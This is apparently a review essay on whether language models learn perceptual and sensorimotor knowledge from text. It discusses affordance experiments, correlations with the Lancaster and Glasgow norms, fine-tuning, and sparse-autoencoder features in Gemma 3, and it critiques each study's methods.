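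Some evidence suggests that the missing information was perceptual. In 2012 Brendan Johns and Michael Jones combined word vectors learned from text with perceptual norms, which are people's descriptions or ratings of what things are like. When a word had no norms, their model could infer its perceptual features from similar words that did. Jones and colleagues report that the model reproduced the human ordering on Glenberg and Robertson's sentences, with the verb closest to the related object, less close to the afforded one and furthest from the non-afforded one. Adding perceptual information was therefore enough to fix the older method, but it wasn't necessary for separating the shirt from the glasses, since GPT-3 did that without it. The norms also came from people, so the model received the results of human perception but didn't perceive anything itself.

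### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the 18 scenarios on a later model. Glenberg and Cameron Jones came closest in 2023, in The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*. They put three of the choices to GPT-3 as questions, and it got all three wrong. It chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering hair. GPT-4 got all three right. They noted that it might have learned from earlier inputs or benefited from its size or its training on images. They couldn't repeat the surprisal analysis because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time. GPT-4 did fail a new question, answering that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off.

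Using new problems avoids the risk that a model has already seen the answers. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing. In one, the task is to carry water without a glass. The choices include a plate and a fork, which are associated with glasses but won't work, and a swimming cap, which will. A model that relied on association would choose the wrong object, so association can't explain correct answers.

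In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored about 12 percentage points below the 100 human participants when it had to name an object immediately. When prompted to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one percentage point below the humans. The second experiment, with 296 people, let the models answer more freely and added two harder versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% with four options and 11% with nine.

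| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, evaluating each option | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluating each option | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |

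The models' written answers show where the newer ones improved. GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap keeps water out but did not infer that an upturned cap would keep water in, and it chose the cap 10% of the time. GPT-4o chose it every time. Both did badly on the item about cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, which 80% of people got right. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people may need to handle rulers to know that they are thin and hard enough to cut with. That is possible, but the suggestion is based on one item out of 20.

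The gain from evaluating each option supports the idea that earlier models fell short in deliberation as well as knowledge. People may solve such problems differently. In the first experiment, 65% of participants said they had visualized the solution, and only 23% said they had reasoned about properties. Glenberg and Robertson reported that people read afforded sentences as quickly as related ones, which leaves little time to weigh alternatives. GPT-4o's training included images, so its score doesn't show what a model can learn from words alone.

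Looking at a place and saying what one could do there is harder than choosing from a list. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 vision-language models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,043 people on 40 unpublished photographs. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances: listing possible actions, telling a blind person how to walk through the scene, and saying where one might sit.

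These tasks have no single right answer, so the team turned each description into a vector and calculated a distance score:

score = (d − L) / (U − L)

Here d is the distance between the model's descriptions and people's, L is the typical distance between one person's description and the average of other people's descriptions of the same photograph, and U is roughly the distance between descriptions of different photographs. A score of 0 means the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and a score of 1 means they are about as far from people's as descriptions of a different photograph would be.

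Affordance descriptions scored 0.18 higher than the average of the other kinds of task. Better prompts made the models' descriptions of emotions and sensations more human-like but had no detectable effect on affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also found no significant improvement in newer models, and concluded that affordances may require experience of acting in three dimensions. But the evidence on newer models is weaker than this suggests, because the estimated trend was towards improvement and only just missed significance, and its margin of error overlapped with the trends for tasks that did improve.

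To test whether poor vision was the cause, the team gave six of the newer models detailed descriptions of each scene's layout instead of photographs. Their average score on walking and sitting went from 0.16 with photographs to 0.22 with text. Another 800 people given the same text scored 0.11. Poor vision therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, but the newer models' scores were also not far from people's to begin with.

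Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for reporting bias in two collections of 12 million image captions each. Affordance words were only slightly rarer there than emotional words of similar frequency. But the captions hardly ever addressed the reader as "you", while WikiHow's how-to guides did so constantly. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap. Instructions and captions are different genres, and vision-language models also learn from text other than captions.

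Like surprisal, the distance score measures how closely a model's output resembles what people say. If the human participants had all mentioned the bench, a model's answer of a low wall would score worse, even if the wall were suitable for sitting.

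## Word ratings and free descriptions: how closely do models match people?

Psychologists also study sensorimotor knowledge by asking people to rate how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense or body part. The average ratings, called sensorimotor norms, cover thousands of words, whereas the picture and affordance experiments used a few dozen items each. Researchers can also use the norms to compare models with people one sense at a time.

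### The Lancaster and Glasgow norms

The largest English collection is the Lancaster norms, which contain ratings of 39,707 words from 3,500 people (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*). Raters scored each word from 0 to 5 for how much they experience it by sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and interoception (sensations inside the body). They also rated how much they experience it through actions of the hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and torso. The raters were consistent with each other, with reliability between 0.85 and 0.96 out of 1 (Wingfield and Connell, 2023, *Sensorimotor distance*).

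The Glasgow norms mostly cover other aspects of meaning. In *The Glasgow Norms*, Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) had people rate 5,553 words on nine scales, including valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting it is), concreteness, and imageability (how easy it is to picture).

### Four models on 18 dimensions

About 4,442 words appear in both collections. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate these words on seven Glasgow scales, the six senses and the five body parts. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the team changed the question from what "you" experience to what "human beings" experience. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts human ratings, which is the measure needed to judge whether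 text contains the information behind those ratings.

The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the words in two sets of ratings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A model that rates every word one point too high can still score 1.

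GPT-4's correlations with average human ratings were 0.93 for valence and concreteness, 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance (how much control a word makes one feel). They were 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. GPT-4 therefore matched people better on these two sensorimotor scales than on arousal and dominance, although the paper's title counts arousal and dominance as recovered and sensorimotor features as "not" recovered. On a separate set of norms for how people grasp objects, the correlation was 0.88.

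Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than two people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensorimotor | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Six sensory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Five motor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

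The drop is clear, but GPT-4, the strongest model, accounts for all six sensorimotor successes. For sight, touch and hand actions, it even agreed with people slightly better on average than people agreed with each other. The paper's title therefore describes the other three models much better than it describes GPT-4.

The human baseline for the Lancaster dimensions comes from relatively few pairs of people, because few had rated enough of the same words. There were 105 pairs for each sense and 196 for each body part, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale. Small samples make a shortfall harder to detect, so they don't explain why the models fell short more often on the senses and actions. But these pairs may not be typical of the 3,500 raters.

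### Comparing patterns of similarity

A model could order words correctly on every scale and still get their overall similarity wrong. Representational similarity analysis tests for this by treating each word's ratings as coordinates, measuring the distance between every pair of words, and checking whether the model's distances have the same order as a person's.

Here is an invented example with two senses:

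| Word | Person: taste | Person: smell | Model: taste | Model: smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Noodles | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Roses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model ranks the words in the same order as the person on both scales, so each rank correlation is 1. But the distances between the words differ. For the person, pasta and noodles are √((5 − 4)² + (3 − 2)²) = 1.4 apart, noodles and roses 4.5, and pasta and roses 5.1. For the model, the corresponding distances are 3.6, 4.1 and 3.2, so pasta is closer to roses than to noodles. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5.

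Xu and colleagues ran this analysis separately for the non-sensorimotor, sensory and motor ratings, after making the scales comparable. For the OpenAI models, similarity to people was slightly lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensorimotor ones, and far lower for motor ratings. For Google's models, it was far lower for both sensory and motor ratings, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.077). The abstract describes a steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor ratings, but only the OpenAI models clearly show it. The comparisons also did not account for how well one person's distances match another's, so disagreement among people could explain part of the decline.

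### The human ceiling

A correlation of 0.5 between a model's ratings and people's is hard to interpret without knowing the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, estimated this ceiling for 3,611 Lancaster words by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random groups of ten and correlating the groups' average ratings. The table compares the ceiling with three models' rank correlations with human ratings.

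| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4's low score for taste equals the agreement between groups of people. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, and rank correlation gives weight to tiny differences among them. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also reporting Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves and so gives more weight to the few words with high scores. Across the eight models it tested, Pearson's correlation was considerably higher than rank correlation for taste and smell. Some failures were real, however. People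 rated "lemon" 4.45 for taste and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, rated it 0.01.

Lee and colleagues' ceiling is also somewhat low, because it is based on averages over ten people, while the models were compared with averages over at least 20, which are more stable. The standard correction for doubling the number of raters changes a correlation of r to 2r / (1 + r). This raises the ceiling from 0.70 to about 0.82 for sight and from 0.47 to about 0.64 for taste. Measured against the corrected ceiling, GPT-4 was close to human agreement but had not reached it.

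### Whether training on images helped

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text only. Xu and colleagues tested whether the newer models had improved most on dimensions related to vision. For each of the 18 dimensions, they correlated human ratings on that dimension with human ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. These correlations accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The researchers concluded that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's gains.

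The analysis shows where the models improved but not why, because GPT-4 is also thought to be much larger than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not disclosed how their training differed. With only 18 dimensions, a few large gains can dominate the result, and the most visual dimensions had the most room for improvement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that imageability rose from 0.26 to 0.91 and sight from 0.27 to 0.76. Valence could hardly rise because GPT-3.5 had already scored over 0.90. The earlier version also reported weaker patterns when other dimensions replaced sight. This makes it less likely that the link with vision is an artefact, but it doesn't separate the effect of images from that of the other changes.

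Other comparisons count against the claim. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as images, but it matched people less well than GPT-4 on sight (0.44 versus 0.69). Conde and colleagues found no advantage on sight for the multimodal models they tested. Xu and colleagues also report that the more recent DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and they cite this as support for their main result. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so this suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

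### Recovering the ratings from text

A model may score low because it lacks the information or because the question fails to bring it out. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave models the original Lancaster instructions and concluded that the models struggle, but the one-paragraph abstract reports no figures and can't help distinguish between these explanations.

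Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by predicting ratings directly from the word vectors of distributional semantics. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers on the 11 Lancaster dimensions. For 2,859 of the words, they used vectors built only from the text of web pages and news. They fitted a simple linear formula to nine-tenths of these words and used it to predict ratings for the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth held out each time until every word had a prediction.

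The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The distances between words also matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54. For "breakfast", the formula predicted 3.3 for sight and 3.0 for taste, while people gave 3.6 and 4.5.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) found similar results in English. In *Words that make SENSE*, they predicted the Lancaster norms for 34,110 words from three older kinds of text-based vector. Guessing the average rating for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small neural network reduced this to about 0.016. On the original five-point scale, the typical error fell from roughly 0.84 points to 0.63. Taste and smell had the lowest errors, whereas taste had the lowest correlation in Chinese. Both results are partly due to the many words rated near zero,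 which are easy to predict but hard to rank.

These two studies are the clearest evidence in this group that text contains much of the information, including about sight. But the method needs human ratings to find it. It uses text to place "breakfast" near other foods, and people's ratings to identify which differences between words correspond to taste.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, uses human ratings in a similar way. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its score in the similarity analysis rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Its rank correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.8 for seven of the 11 dimensions but was only 0.56 for taste.

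The skill also transferred to other material. A version trained on Dutch sensory ratings scored 0.577 on the English words. It also improved on motor ratings, from 0.105 to 0.345, although its training included no motor ratings. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less, so exposure to facts about the senses was not enough to teach the model to rate words.

Wu and colleagues describe this as steering the model towards more "embodied" representations. A more modest reading is that the model already distinguished the words in relevant ways and learned from people how to express those distinctions as ratings. Its success on new words supports this reading, since ratings of 2,358 words could hardly supply the facts about all the others. The result is weaker evidence than the Chinese study about what can be learned from text alone, because GPT-4o-mini is multimodal.

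### Describing abstract concepts freely

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models with people on two kinds of task to see whether models use what they know the way people do. Rating questions name the relevant sense or feeling, whereas describing a word like "justice" freely requires coming up with the relevant experiences unprompted.

In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Another language model sorted the answers into sensorimotor properties, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of each word's properties in each category and correlated the models' shares with people's across the words.

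The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation of about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did. Barsalou's theory gives inner states a central part in abstract concepts, so they are a natural place to look for a shortage. Sensorimotor properties were about as frequent overall as in people's answers, but the models often attached them to different words. Claude Opus 4.6's correlation for sensorimotor properties was only 0.20.

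Sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01, so the automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap. Two other features of the comparison exaggerate the gap. The human answers came from German speakers, while the models received English translations. Each model also answered ten times, which is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a group, and one person's answers would not correlate with the group average at 0.97 either.

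The second experiment avoids the translation problem but still found a large gap. It used a different set of categories and 236 English abstract words, and the best correlation was about 0.36, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The models' descriptions of ordinary objects were also far from people's, with a best score of only 0.53 on concrete words and a human ceiling above 0.9. Chlapanis and colleagues nevertheless say that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words.

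Direct ratings gave a very different result. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an average correlation of 0.76. The main text gives a ceiling of about 0.89, but the appendix gives 0.78, which would leave the best models almost level with people. On the five sensory scales, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.87 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.89, so the negative claim in Xu and colleagues' title no longer holds for the best models' sensory ratings. Movement remained a weakness, with scores of 0.39 and 0.19, but it had only one scale.

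A fairly small model can rate sensory content well without images. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the sensory scales, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model of the same size, scored 0.30. The two models also differ in their later training, so the gap doesn't show that images lowered the score.

### Features inside Gemma 3

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the same information inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became active when the model was about to produce nouns from one category, such as sensorimotor words, and compared the features' activity with human ratings of other words.

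For most of the 14 scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. In the smaller model, a feature that responded to edible things had a correlation of 0.58, even though the model's own sensory ratings had an average correlation of −0.09 with people's. This suggests that a model can hold information that doesn't show in its answers. The feature correlations are probably too high, though, because the team chose the best of many candidate features using the same human ratings they then used to report the correlations.

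Artificially strengthening a feature also changed the smaller model's free descriptions. Strengthening a sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor properties by 5.3%, and strengthening a social feature raised the share of social ones by 14.7%. But many of the features also responded to words outside their category, and these results are far from showing that the model simulates an experience in Barsalou's sense.

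### Whether larger models will close the gap

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that further scaling or better training on text will probably not close the gap in free description. In their results, larger models did not consistently do better. Llama and Qwen3 improved with size, but the larger of OpenAI's two open models did worse than the smaller one, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest score of all, 0.20, compared with 0.27 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 8B matched Llama 3.1 70B, with both scoring about 0.37.

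Larger models did much better at rating sensory content directly. Gemma 3's sensory score rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.33 with 12 billion and 0.70 with 27 billion, and Llama's rose from −0.16 to 0.73. However, larger models were no better at listing the properties that people list.

This is reasonable evidence that size alone is not enough. The part about training is much less secure, because the team didn't train any of the models on human descriptions. Wu and colleagues' results show how far human ratings of a few thousand words can move a model's own ratings, and the same approach might work for descriptions. The instructions may also matter, because Xu and colleagues asked their models to predict what people experience, whereas the instructions for the free-description task were to give whatever came to mind. A model might be able to predict what people would list and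 still give a different list, so a fairer test would also have it predict people's answers.
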